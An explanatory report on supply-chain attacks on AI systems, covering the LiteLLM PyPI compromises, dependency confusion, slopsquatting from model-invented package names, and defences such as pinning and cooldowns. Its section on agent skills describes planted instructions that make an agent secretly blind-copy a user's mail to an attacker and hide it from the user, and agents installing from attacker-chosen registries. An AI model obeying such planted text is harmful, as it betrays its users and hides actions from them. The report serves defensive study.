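# Software supply-chain attacks on AI systems: compromised packages, substituted models, false bills of materials and compromised verifiers

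## What makes up the software supply chain of an AI system, and where can it be attacked?

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker alters a library, build tool or update that the victim gets from somebody else, instead of attacking the victim's own defences. The victim then installs the altered software as part of its normal routine. The standard example is SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that intruders had entered the company's build system as early as 2019. They inserted a backdoor during the build, so the source code stayed clean. The company then signed the update (a signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved a given file), and some 18,000 customers installed it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

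AI systems are exposed to the same supply-chain attacks as other software, and to new ones. Anyone who runs a language model depends on ordinary software and on files that ordinary software does not have, most importantly the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. An attacker can hide hostile code in a software package or replace the model a user meant to download with a different one. The bill of materials, which lists a system's components, can be false. An attacker can also take over the tools people use to detect these problems, because those tools are themselves software from somebody else.

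### From download to service

For example, a team at an insurance company might want a private assistant for its claims staff. It could pick an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and serve it from a Python program on its own machines.

The team will probably serve the model with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model once and lets many users query it in parallel. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes it as the de facto industry standard. The team supplies only the name of a model, perhaps some settings, and the weights if no public repository holds them. It installs vLLM with one command, which tells a package manager to fetch the program from PyPI, the public registry for Python. A registry is a service that distributes artifacts, and an artifact is any file that people produce and pass on when building a system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels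 for Software Artifacts), an industry framework of graded security requirements, describes a registry as turning a changeable name into an unchangeable file. The name "vllm" leads to one file today and to another after the next release, so whoever controls the link between name and file decides what every user of the name receives.

vLLM does not arrive alone. It needs other packages, its dependencies, and these bring in further packages, its transitive dependencies. Much of its fast computation comes from external libraries such as FlashInfer. The team made one choice and got a long list of suppliers it has never heard of.

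The model comes from Hugging Face, a registry for models and datasets. *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, from theCUBE Research, counts 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. A model repository is a folder that holds the weights, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes, configuration files and sometimes Python code that the server must run to assemble the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) likens such registries to package registries and cites earlier work that found models' dependencies are often implicit and poorly tracked.

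The team now packs the server, its libraries and parts of an operating system into a container image, a bundle with everything the program needs to start. An automated system called a build pipeline fetches the code, tests it, builds the image and publishes it. Pipelines hold credentials for registries and production machines, and one pipeline may publish Python packages, container images and model files. The image and a copy of the weights go into storage, and the production machines fetch them and start the service.

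A careful team also pins what it uses. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or, more strictly, to one exact hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if any bit of the file changes. For models, the usual pin is a revision, a particular saved state of the repository. Pins can still fail. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2301* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that vLLM before version 0.22.0 applied revision pins inconsistently. A team that had reviewed and pinned one revision could still load code or weights from whatever the repository's default revision held that day. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, from the American government's vulnerability database, concerns vLLM versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.18.0, in which two files allowed code from model repositories to run even when the operator had explicitly refused it. Both flaws were accidental,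 but in each case the operator's correct setting had no effect on part of what the server loaded.

### How large the chain is

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured the supply chain of a reference stack that covers data collection, training and deployment, and so is larger than the insurance team's server. They started with the functions such a system needs, such as a training orchestrator, a model registry or a vector store (a database for text that software has converted into numbers). They used a language model to propose open-source candidates for each function. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog or a systems paper, documented its use in production, and they made sure every function had at least one project. The final stack contained 48 projects, each fixed at one released version.

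Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the transitive packages add another 309 million. Anyone who selects these projects therefore also takes on nearly four lines of transitive code for every line in the projects themselves. Software for containers, deployment and monitoring accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines. All the other layers use it, so a compromise there can reach data collection, training and serving at once.

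The count of 392 million lines is too low in some respects. Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components, where package managers offer less help, and their graph omits GPU drivers and calls to the Linux kernel. The line totals exclude generated code and bundled copies of other people's code. They also exclude weights and datasets, because the study counts only lines of software. For the insurance team, however, the figure is too high, because the team serves a model but does not train one, and much of any installed library never runs. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude for the code that an operator of a full stack takes on trust.

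Repositories of open-source language models often declare few dependencies or none. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the GitHub repositories of 52 such models. Only 30 had a dependency file, listing 11.9 packages on average, while the code of all 52 together imported 388 different third-party packages. Among the models with dependency files, 75.8% included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. This percentage measures how well dependencies are maintained, not how often they are compromised, because a vulnerability is normally an honest mistake, whereas a supply-chain attack plants the flaw on purpose. Still, a team that has lost track of which old versions it runs is less likely to notice a malicious new one.

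### Files people can inspect, and weights

Although there is a lot of this code, a person can in principle read it. Cesarano and Monperrus use the term "symbolic artifacts" for files whose behaviour follows from explicit logic, such as training scripts, container images, prompt templates and deployment settings. An auditor can inspect these files, compare two versions, or regenerate them from source.

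Weights belong to a different class, which the two researchers call "trained artifacts". So do the files people derive from weights: fine-tuning adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model for a task), merged models, and quantized copies, which store the numbers at lower precision to save memory. Data and chance shape these numbers during training, and inspecting them does not reveal what the model will do. A hash still shows whether two copies of a weight file are identical, but the team cannot rebuild the file from its ingredients and compare, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. If the file was already bad when its maker first computed the hash, later copies will still match that hash.

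The team's model folder contains files of both classes, and an attacker can tamper with either. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the readable class. A malicious developer takes a harmless model, leaves its weights unchanged, adds a modified wrapper (code that runs around the model) and uploads the bundle again as if it were the official release. The hash of the weights still matches, but the model's behaviour changes whenever the wrapper's hidden conditions hold.

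### What attackers want and where they stand

Some attackers want to steal credentials. A machine that builds or serves AI systems tends to hold keys to cloud accounts and databases, and early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that collected such secrets. Others want to run their own code on someone else's hardware. In 2024, a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' machines, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that the cyber-security agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026. A third aim, specific to AI, is to change what the model does. For example, the insurers' assistant might recommend paying any claim that contains a certain phrase, but behave correctly on every test that lacks it.

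An attacker needs a position somewhere along the chain. An obvious one is a package maintainer's account, since whoever logs in as the maintainer can publish under the maintainer's name. A build pipeline is better still, because the vendor then releases the tampered product through its official channel, as happened at SolarWinds. An attacker who controls a registry, or a mirror that copies one, can answer a request for one file with another. SLSA gives the example of a researcher who ran mirrors for several popular registries and could have served malicious packages from them. Some attackers target the storage behind a download link. At Codecov, a company that makes tools for testing software, somebody used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage area from which customers downloaded.

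Insiders can attack a project without breaking in. A contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap used legitimate access to its code to redirect money to themselves. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recounts how an attacker gradually earned a maintainer's rights to XZ Utils, a compression library on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend, and then added a backdoor. Attackers with no access to a project can register a package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for users to mistype the popular name.

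The checking tool is the easiest point of attack to overlook. A scanner in a build pipeline reads everything that passes through, often has access to the pipeline's credentials, and produces the result that later steps rely on. An attacker who controls the scanner may be able to steal those credentials and make it pass a malicious file.

The attacker in this model also has limits. They cannot break the cryptography, so they cannot construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, or sign without access to the signing key or identity. They do not control the chips, and they do not start with control of the team's production machines, which would make a supply-chain attack unnecessary. They start from one position, though credentials stolen there may give them access to others. Whatever they alter must keep working well enough that nobody investigates.

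### A rule for accepting artifacts

The team has several kinds of evidence to use against this attacker besides hashes and signatures. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as who built it or which tests it passed. Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made, and it usually takes the form of an attestation. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of components, and an AIBOM extends the list to models, datasets and training details. SLSA compares the SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and its own requirements to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. A scanner searches a file for known malicious patterns. A verifier is any tool or service whose verdict decides whether an artifact is accepted, such as a scanner or signature checker. SLSA uses the word more narrowly, for a party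 that inspects provenance.

Together, these checks appear to leave few gaps if a user accepts an artifact only when its hash matches, its signature and provenance are valid, its bill of materials shows no problems, and the scanner reports it clean.

The closest published counterpart is *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), which proposes a gate that every model, adapter, dataset or package must pass before it enters training or deployment. The artifact's maker supplies signed claims about how it was made and how others may safely use it, each tied to the artifact's hash so that nobody can reattach the claims to another file. The gate checks signatures and provenance where they exist, enforces safe file formats, runs scans, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact. It is more lenient than the rule above. Many artifacts lack trustworthy provenance, so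 the gate falls back on scanning and safe loading for these and quarantines doubtful ones. The paper is a position paper with an evaluation plan but no results yet, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis cannot fully detect subtle backdoors in a model's behaviour.

Every condition in the rule establishes something, and for every one there is an attack that leaves it satisfied.

| Condition | What a pass establishes | Attack that still passes |
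|---|---|---|
| The hash matches | The file is identical to the one whose hash the team recorded | Tampering before anyone recorded the hash, or in a neighbouring file that the hash does not cover |
| The signature is valid | The holder of the expected key or identity approved the file | Theft of the key or account, or a malicious maintainer |
| The provenance is valid | The named pipeline attests that it built the file from the named source | Compromise of the pipeline, or hostile code already in the source or a dependency |
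| The bill of materials shows nothing bad | No listed component has a known problem | A component missing from the list, a false entry, or a hostile component that nobody has reported |
| The scanner reports the file clean | Nothing in the file matched the scanner's rules | Code in a form the rules do not cover, or a backdoor in the weights |
| All of them together | The verifier returned five passes | Compromise of the verifier |

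NCSC New Zealand points out that checksums, hashes and signatures show only that a file matches what its source published, so they do not detect changes made before publication. A hash check can also miss tampering if the team copied the expected hash from the same web page as the file, because an attacker who controls the page can change both.

Signatures and provenance mostly shift trust rather than remove the need for it. If users accept only packages signed with a certain key, SLSA's analysis treats access to that key as the real registry. By design, SLSA does not address producers who deliberately make malicious software, and the level it assigns to an artifact does not depend on the levels of the artifact's dependencies. The team's copy of vLLM could therefore have impeccable provenance even if a library it needs has none.

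The five conditions tend to fail together, which is more troubling than any single gap. If each missed one attack in ten, independently of the others, all five would miss only one in 100,000. But an intruder in a build pipeline can defeat three of them at once, because the pipeline computes the hash of the tampered file, signs it and issues provenance that correctly names the pipeline. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the same outcome for a compromised training cluster, whose poisoned model would carry a valid chain of attestations. The bill of materials offers little help, since a genuine component with a few hostile lines added is still listed under the same name. Detection then depends on the scanner, and NCSC New Zealand notes that malicious model files continue to get past the security checks of popular sharing platforms and that the effectiveness of security tools for AI can be hard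 to verify.

### Published taxonomies

Catalogues of these attacks differ mainly in what they count. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 supply-chain threat types in four groups. Seven concern flaws in model files and their formats, five the manipulation of models and training data, five the compromise of dependencies and distribution channels, and five the effects at run time (though the text names six for this last group). The run-time group overlaps somewhat with the others, because code that executes when a model loads is usually the result of a threat from another group. An older taxonomy by Ladisa and colleagues, summarised by Cesarano and Monperrus, covers open-source software in general and is much more detailed, with 107 attack vectors mapped to 33 mitigations. For language models, Liu and colleagues cite a list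 of 12 risks, ranging from poisoned data to flaws in deployment. SLSA's table follows an artifact from producer to user and gives a known case for almost every step.

Most of the attacks in the table above fit these schemes. Cisco's 22 types include malicious packages, look-alike names, swapped artifacts and tampered metadata. The last of these is the closest match to a false bill of materials. Neither Cisco's list nor SLSA's table of threats has a separate entry for a hostile scanner or signature checker, and Tan and colleagues assume that the environment running their gate can enforce its checks.

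## How do compromised packages reach AI systems?

A package manager cannot determine whether the person who uploaded a file is trustworthy. An attacker can therefore trick someone into requesting the wrong package name, or change the code that a trusted name installs. Most malicious uploads depend on wrong names. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people create 700 to 800 new projects on the Python registry every day, and most of its malware arrives as new projects. Attackers less often put malicious code into a package that is already popular, but when they do, they don't need to lure victims.

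### Wrong names

The oldest method is to publish a malicious package under a name that resembles a legitimate one. This works because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

Many organisations keep their own packages in a separate registry. In a dependency confusion attack, an outsider registers the name of one of these packages in the public registry, and the package manager may silently prefer the public copy, even though the user typed the name correctly. This happened in December 2022 to PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks. Its nightly builds, which are test versions published daily, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch served from its own index. Somebody registered torchtriton on PyPI, and pip, the standard Python installer, installed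 that copy instead. The malicious package collected files from users' machines, including private keys.

Language models that write code have added a third source of wrong names. A model often gives the command to install the packages its program needs, and sometimes one of those packages does not exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers the missing name, and a developer who runs the command installs the attacker's code. The attacker can find promising names by asking the same models ordinary programming questions, and Churilov estimates that a search as large as his costs about $1,160.

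In April 2026, Churilov asked five models some 40,000 questions each, half about Python and half about JavaScript. He took the questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues so he could compare the results. In November he checked the suspicious names against the live registries, using two independent methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented if no package had that name when the model answered. The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one invented name.

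For models from 2023 and 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore hardly improved, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model Churilov tested, has caught up with the commercial ones at 4.8%. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates for all five models, mainly because they counted correct code as wrong when a module and its package had different names. The models may have seen the questions during training, which would lower the new rates, and GPT-5.4-mini refused almost a third of the questions. The study also leaves out agents that can look a package up before recommending it, and laboratories have released stronger models since April.

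Small models that people run on their own machines invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares smaller and larger versions within three families of open models. On average, the smaller versions invented 38% to 48% of the packages they recommended, compared with 18% to 28% for the larger ones. For Rust, a less common language than Python, the smallest Qwen model invented 63% of the packages it recommended. A team that chooses a small local model to keep its code private may be accepting this risk without knowing it.

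Models also tend to accept a wrong package name from the user. In one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models went along with a request for help with an npm package that does not exist. The model with the lowest error rate in that study described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product, which would reassure a user who might otherwise have checked.

Attackers have so far registered few of the package names that Churilov's models invented. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. Churilov accidentally exposed part of his list in April, which let him test whether publication attracts registrations. About 1% of the names were registered in both the published and unpublished groups,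 but the groups were so small that the test could have detected only a rise to roughly 10%.

Churilov's definition excludes any name that somebody had already taken when the model answered, so that 1% is not the chance that a wrong suggestion leads to a stranger's package. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) counts such names and reports that half of the names invented by two small local models already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov also found at least 23 names that models still suggest even though the registries had once removed malware published under them. The five models he tested had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several AI companies at once. Four of the 104 belong to an organisation's reserved namespace, so outsiders cannot register them.

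### Trusted projects in the wrong hands

To publish under a trusted name, an attacker needs the maintainer's account, a publishing token (a secret string that lets a program upload packages without a password), or control of the workflow that builds releases. PyPI traced the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images, to the project's automated workflows on GitHub, where its code is hosted, and then to its PyPI token. The malicious releases mined cryptocurrency, which slows a machine down and tends to attract attention. Attackers in 2026 have mostly sought credentials, which they can steal without slowing the machine.

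LiteLLM was an attractive target because the machines that run it tend to hold keys to several model providers. According to PyPI, LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

Attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credential through Trivy, a compromised vulnerability scanner that ran in the project's build pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three mistakes that let the attackers obtain and use the credential. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the pipeline fetched the compromised one. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read the release credentials, which it did not need. Those credentials were also permanent, so they remained usable after the scan ended.

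On 24 March 2026 the attackers used the stolen credential to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Neither matched a release in LiteLLM's public code repository, which the company says the attackers did not alter. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in LiteLLM's proxy server component and ran only when a program loaded that component, so someone who used LiteLLM only as a library to call models could install 1.82.7 without harm.

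Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later and removed this limitation. It added a startup file that Python executes every time it starts, whatever program the user wants to run. The installer's own Python process is already running when the file arrives, so the malware may not run until Python next starts, which in an automated build is usually seconds later. PyPI and FutureSearch, the company that discovered the attack, both describe the malware less strictly, as running on installation.

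Both versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which open remote machines), database passwords, configuration files containing secrets, and cryptocurrency wallets. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a server the attackers controlled. In 1.82.8, the server's address contained LiteLLM's name. If that version ran inside a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that jointly run containers, it also tried to read the cluster's secrets and put a backdoor on every machine.

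A programming error exposed the attack, and without it the theft would probably have gone on for longer. The startup file launched a second Python process to carry out the theft. Python runs this file every time it starts, so the second process ran it again and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how this happened to a FutureSearch engineer after a plugin for the code editor Cursor installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The engineer at first suspected that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was stuck in a loop, then used Claude Code to find the real cause. Hundreds of bot accounts flooded the public discussion of the attack on GitHub.

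### How long the packages were available

Accounts of how long the compromised packages were available in the March attack range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes. But PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and 1 hour 12 minutes from that report to the quarantine (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

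PyPI's figure is correct. Counted from 10:39, it puts the first report at 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. FutureSearch's log from that day shows that at 11:58 an engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI, found the malicious file in it and wrote to PyPI's security team, so the packages cannot have been in quarantine since 11:25, as the shorter estimate requires. The five-hour figure probably comes from LiteLLM's advice that anyone who installed the package before 16:00 may be affected. Dholakia and Jaff say the company and PyPI had deleted the files by then.

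The correction also raises the number of downloads from the 46,996 that FutureSearch counted in its 46 minutes to the more than 119,000 that PyPI counted over the whole period. PyPI infers from its total that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that directly depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the compromised versions. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

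### Mercor and the AI laboratories

The best-known victim was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach. Mercor's customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Such a firm knows a good deal about how its customers train their models, because the tasks it gives its experts show what the customers want the models to learn.

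TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its existing projects and examined whether the attackers had obtained its training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations and that the training methods of leading models may have been exposed. Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the loss, and the leak of training methods was suspected but not established.

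The consequences for Mercor's contractors were more definite. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. One of the suits covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but by July it was in talks about a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of April (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

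The laboratories could be affected without installing the malicious package. Even if Meta had pinned every dependency in its own systems, it would still have had to find out what information had leaked from a supplier's machine.

### The second LiteLLM attack

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated the stages of its pipeline and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI scheme that accepts uploads from a specified build workflow and uses short-lived credentials. FutureSearch had argued that this scheme would have prevented the attack, which is plausible because the attackers uploaded from outside the pipeline with a stolen token. But on 21 October 2026, a malicious version, 1.107.0, came out of LiteLLM's own release pipeline.

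Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to May, when someone at the company accidentally committed the master key for an internal tool for running coding agents to a public repository. Colleagues noticed, removed the file containing the key and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The tool needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave control of every repository, and the attacker used it to extract the tokens of two more engineers.

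Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker first tried to get a change into the release repository by the normal route, but it was not approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions, started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the two-person rule even if the company had not relaxed it.

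The October attack also compromised LiteLLM's official container images, which had been safe in March. PyPI froze the package after about 1 hour 45 minutes, and LiteLLM took nearly another hour to remove the images because it had to wake the people who had access to them. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense. Martin links the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two of its alleged members. Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

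### What the download counts mean

A figure such as 119,000 or 49,000 is the number of download requests for a file. It can be much higher than the number of affected organisations, because an automated pipeline may reinstall everything for each test and download the same package dozens of times a day. It can also be too low, because a company's internal mirror may fetch a package once and pass it to hundreds of machines, and a container image built during the attack still contains the malware after the registry has removed it.

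A machine can install a compromised package without losing any secrets. In the 46 minutes FutureSearch analyzed, 14,532 of the downloads were of version 1.82.7, whose malware ran only if a program loaded the proxy server. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as an environment where the malware ran. That is a reasonable upper estimate for those downloads, but some of the environments may have been temporary build machines that held no valuable secrets or had no internet connection to send them over. An attacker also cannot use a stolen key after its owner has replaced it.

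The number of publicly confirmed breaches, by contrast, is likely to be too low, because victims may not know they were breached or may see no reason to disclose it. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had confirmed a breach from the October release, although someone was already trying out the stolen credentials. The public record shows tens of thousands of downloads and a few confirmed victims, which is not enough for a good estimate of how many organisations lost anything.

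### Worms, and a package near a signing key

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from the machines of developers who install it, and attackers use the tokens to infect those developers' own packages. A worm automates this cycle. It searches the machine for a token and publishes infected versions of the packages the token controls, which spread the worm to other developers who install them. The attackers don't need to choose targets, and the worm can reach users they don't know about.

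The ChainDrop worm spread in August 2026, and in September another worm crossed between npm and PyPI. Separate registries offer little protection because a developer who publishes in both JavaScript and Python may well keep the credentials for both registries on the same machine. Sources disagree about how many packages ChainDrop infected. Such totals are hard to compare because one source may count package names and another every infected version, and early totals miss packages that researchers find later.

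The damage a compromised package can do depends greatly on where it is installed. On a developer's laptop, it threatens that developer's accounts. In March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, and the malicious version reached the workflow OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Because that workflow had access to a signing key, the attackers might have been able to make their own program pass as OpenAI's. The compromise of TanStack, another JavaScript project, also affected OpenAI.

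### Skills and tool servers

AI agents, programs in which a language model runs commands and edits files for a user, often depend on third-party skills and tool servers that ordinary package managers don't track. A skill is a folder of written instructions that teaches an agent a task, often with scripts. A tool server offers the agent functions such as searching a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. While a package's documentation is only for people to read, an agent acts on the text of a skill, so a malicious sentence in it can be as effective as malicious code.

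Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They first searched for 14 suspicious patterns, using text matching for the scripts and a language model for the instructions. They then ran each of the 4,287 matches in an isolated container with fake credentials as bait and recorded its files, system calls and network traffic. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

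That is 0.16% of the collection, and it is a lower bound. Each test lasted at most 60 seconds, so the tests missed skills that waited longer or waited for a particular command. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the rejected candidates and judged 1.9% to be attacks the test had missed, which would mean about 80 more among all the rejected candidates. Another 93% contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. The paper does not establish how many of those would have done harm, but the number could far exceed the confirmed count. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run in a container.

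One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a template, each impersonating a different brand, so there were far fewer independent attackers than skills. Most of the malicious skills stole data, often by downloading and running further code. A smaller group relied only on instructions. One email skill included instructions to send the attacker a blind copy of messages and not to mention it to the user. Another was a copy of a legitimate slide-making skill with three added lines that uploaded the user's files. A third redirected the agent's requests to the attacker's server and replaced the user's chosen Claude model with a different one. Overall, 84% of the hostile elements were in the instruction files, which a scanner built for program code would not check.

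On ClawHub, another public registry of skills, the proportion of malicious skills seems to have been far higher. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March count by Cisco of more than 800, roughly 20% of the registry, all from one campaign. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 confirmed by hand, counting copies under different names separately, and notes that its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) uses 703. These figures differ in date and standard of proof, and none gives a rate for skills in general. There is even less data on tool servers. Liu and colleagues left them out, although one of the malicious skills in their study included a ready-made connection to a tool server in the attacker's workspace. The plugin that brought LiteLLM to FutureSearch also used the tool-server protocol.

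Of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, 86% offered a harmless-looking task but presented malware as something the user or agent had to install first. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on setup instructions that an attacker had altered. The agents often noticed a suspicious package name, but when the instructions pointed to an untrusted registry, they installed from it almost every time. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to check.

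## How well do defences against malicious packages work?

A malicious release does harm after the attacker uploads it, a user's installer selects it, and a program runs its code. The registry can withdraw the release, and the user can refuse new or unexpected versions. A scanner can read the code, or a sandbox (an isolated environment) can run it. If all of these fail, the attacker still gains little from a machine that holds no credentials.

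### Pinning

Pinning takes effect when the installer selects a version. A version pin is weaker than a hash pin because a release on PyPI can consist of several files. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and a version pin would not have blocked it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026), although no confirmed attack on PyPI had used this route. PyPI warns that the widely used `pip freeze` command records only versions. A proper lock file lists a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies.

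Pinning only direct dependencies can increase a project's exposure to malicious updates. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated how the dependencies of npm projects would have changed over 12 months with and without such pins. In projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories they studied, pinning the direct ones did not reduce exposure and could increase it. The transitive packages keep changing, and npm can install several versions of one package side by side when the pins conflict. A lock file avoids this problem for a finished application, but a library's author cannot pass one on to the library's users. The researchers estimate that pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen npm packages would cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%, and by up to 75% if npm let packages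 pass on their whole list of pinned dependencies.

Teams also have to update their pinned dependencies eventually. A team that updates while a malicious version is available will record that version's hash and keep reinstalling it, at least from any mirror that still has it.

### How fast registries remove malware

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a suspicious project, which blocks all downloads while they investigate. PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days.

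These times start when somebody files a report, so users are exposed for longer. In the March attack on LiteLLM, more than half of the two and a half hours passed before the first report. The attack on Telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, came from the same leak of credentials and was first reported after 1 hour 45 minutes. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted people and automatically quarantines a package when it receives enough of them. Telnyx was quarantined this way, but only almost two hours after the first report, a longer delay than for the manual quarantine of LiteLLM.

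Malware in obscure packages can survive much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It was downloaded 37,100 times, less than a third as many as the malicious LiteLLM versions were in one morning. Removing a package from the registry also leaves copies elsewhere. For the benchmark in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered 4,547 malicious package versions from mirrors after npm had stopped serving them.

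### Waiting before adopting a release

If registries remove most malicious updates within hours, users can avoid them with a cooldown, which means refusing any release less than a few days old. The best measurement comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40. The removal time of the remaining one is unknown. A three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day wait, because those 40 releases were all removed within 2.5 days.

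*Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports a slightly less favourable earlier count by the engineer William Woodruff, in which eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week. Several of Santos-Grueiro's releases belong to the same attack. Counted by attack, the one-day wait stops 10 of 12, which is closer to Woodruff's result. Both samples contain only attacks that somebody noticed and documented, so they probably underrepresent malware that survives for years.

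*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that nobody knows how long detection would take if everyone waited. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises the same problem on moral grounds, arguing that people who wait rely on others to install the malware first and get hurt. The March attack supports this, since FutureSearch found the malware only because it crashed an engineer's machine. But some detection needs no victims, because security researchers regularly scan new uploads to PyPI, and a longer wait gives them more time. Attackers could respond by writing malware that stays inactive for a week, which would hide it from users but not necessarily from someone who reads the code. The measured benefit is best read as what a user gains today, while many others still install new releases immediately.

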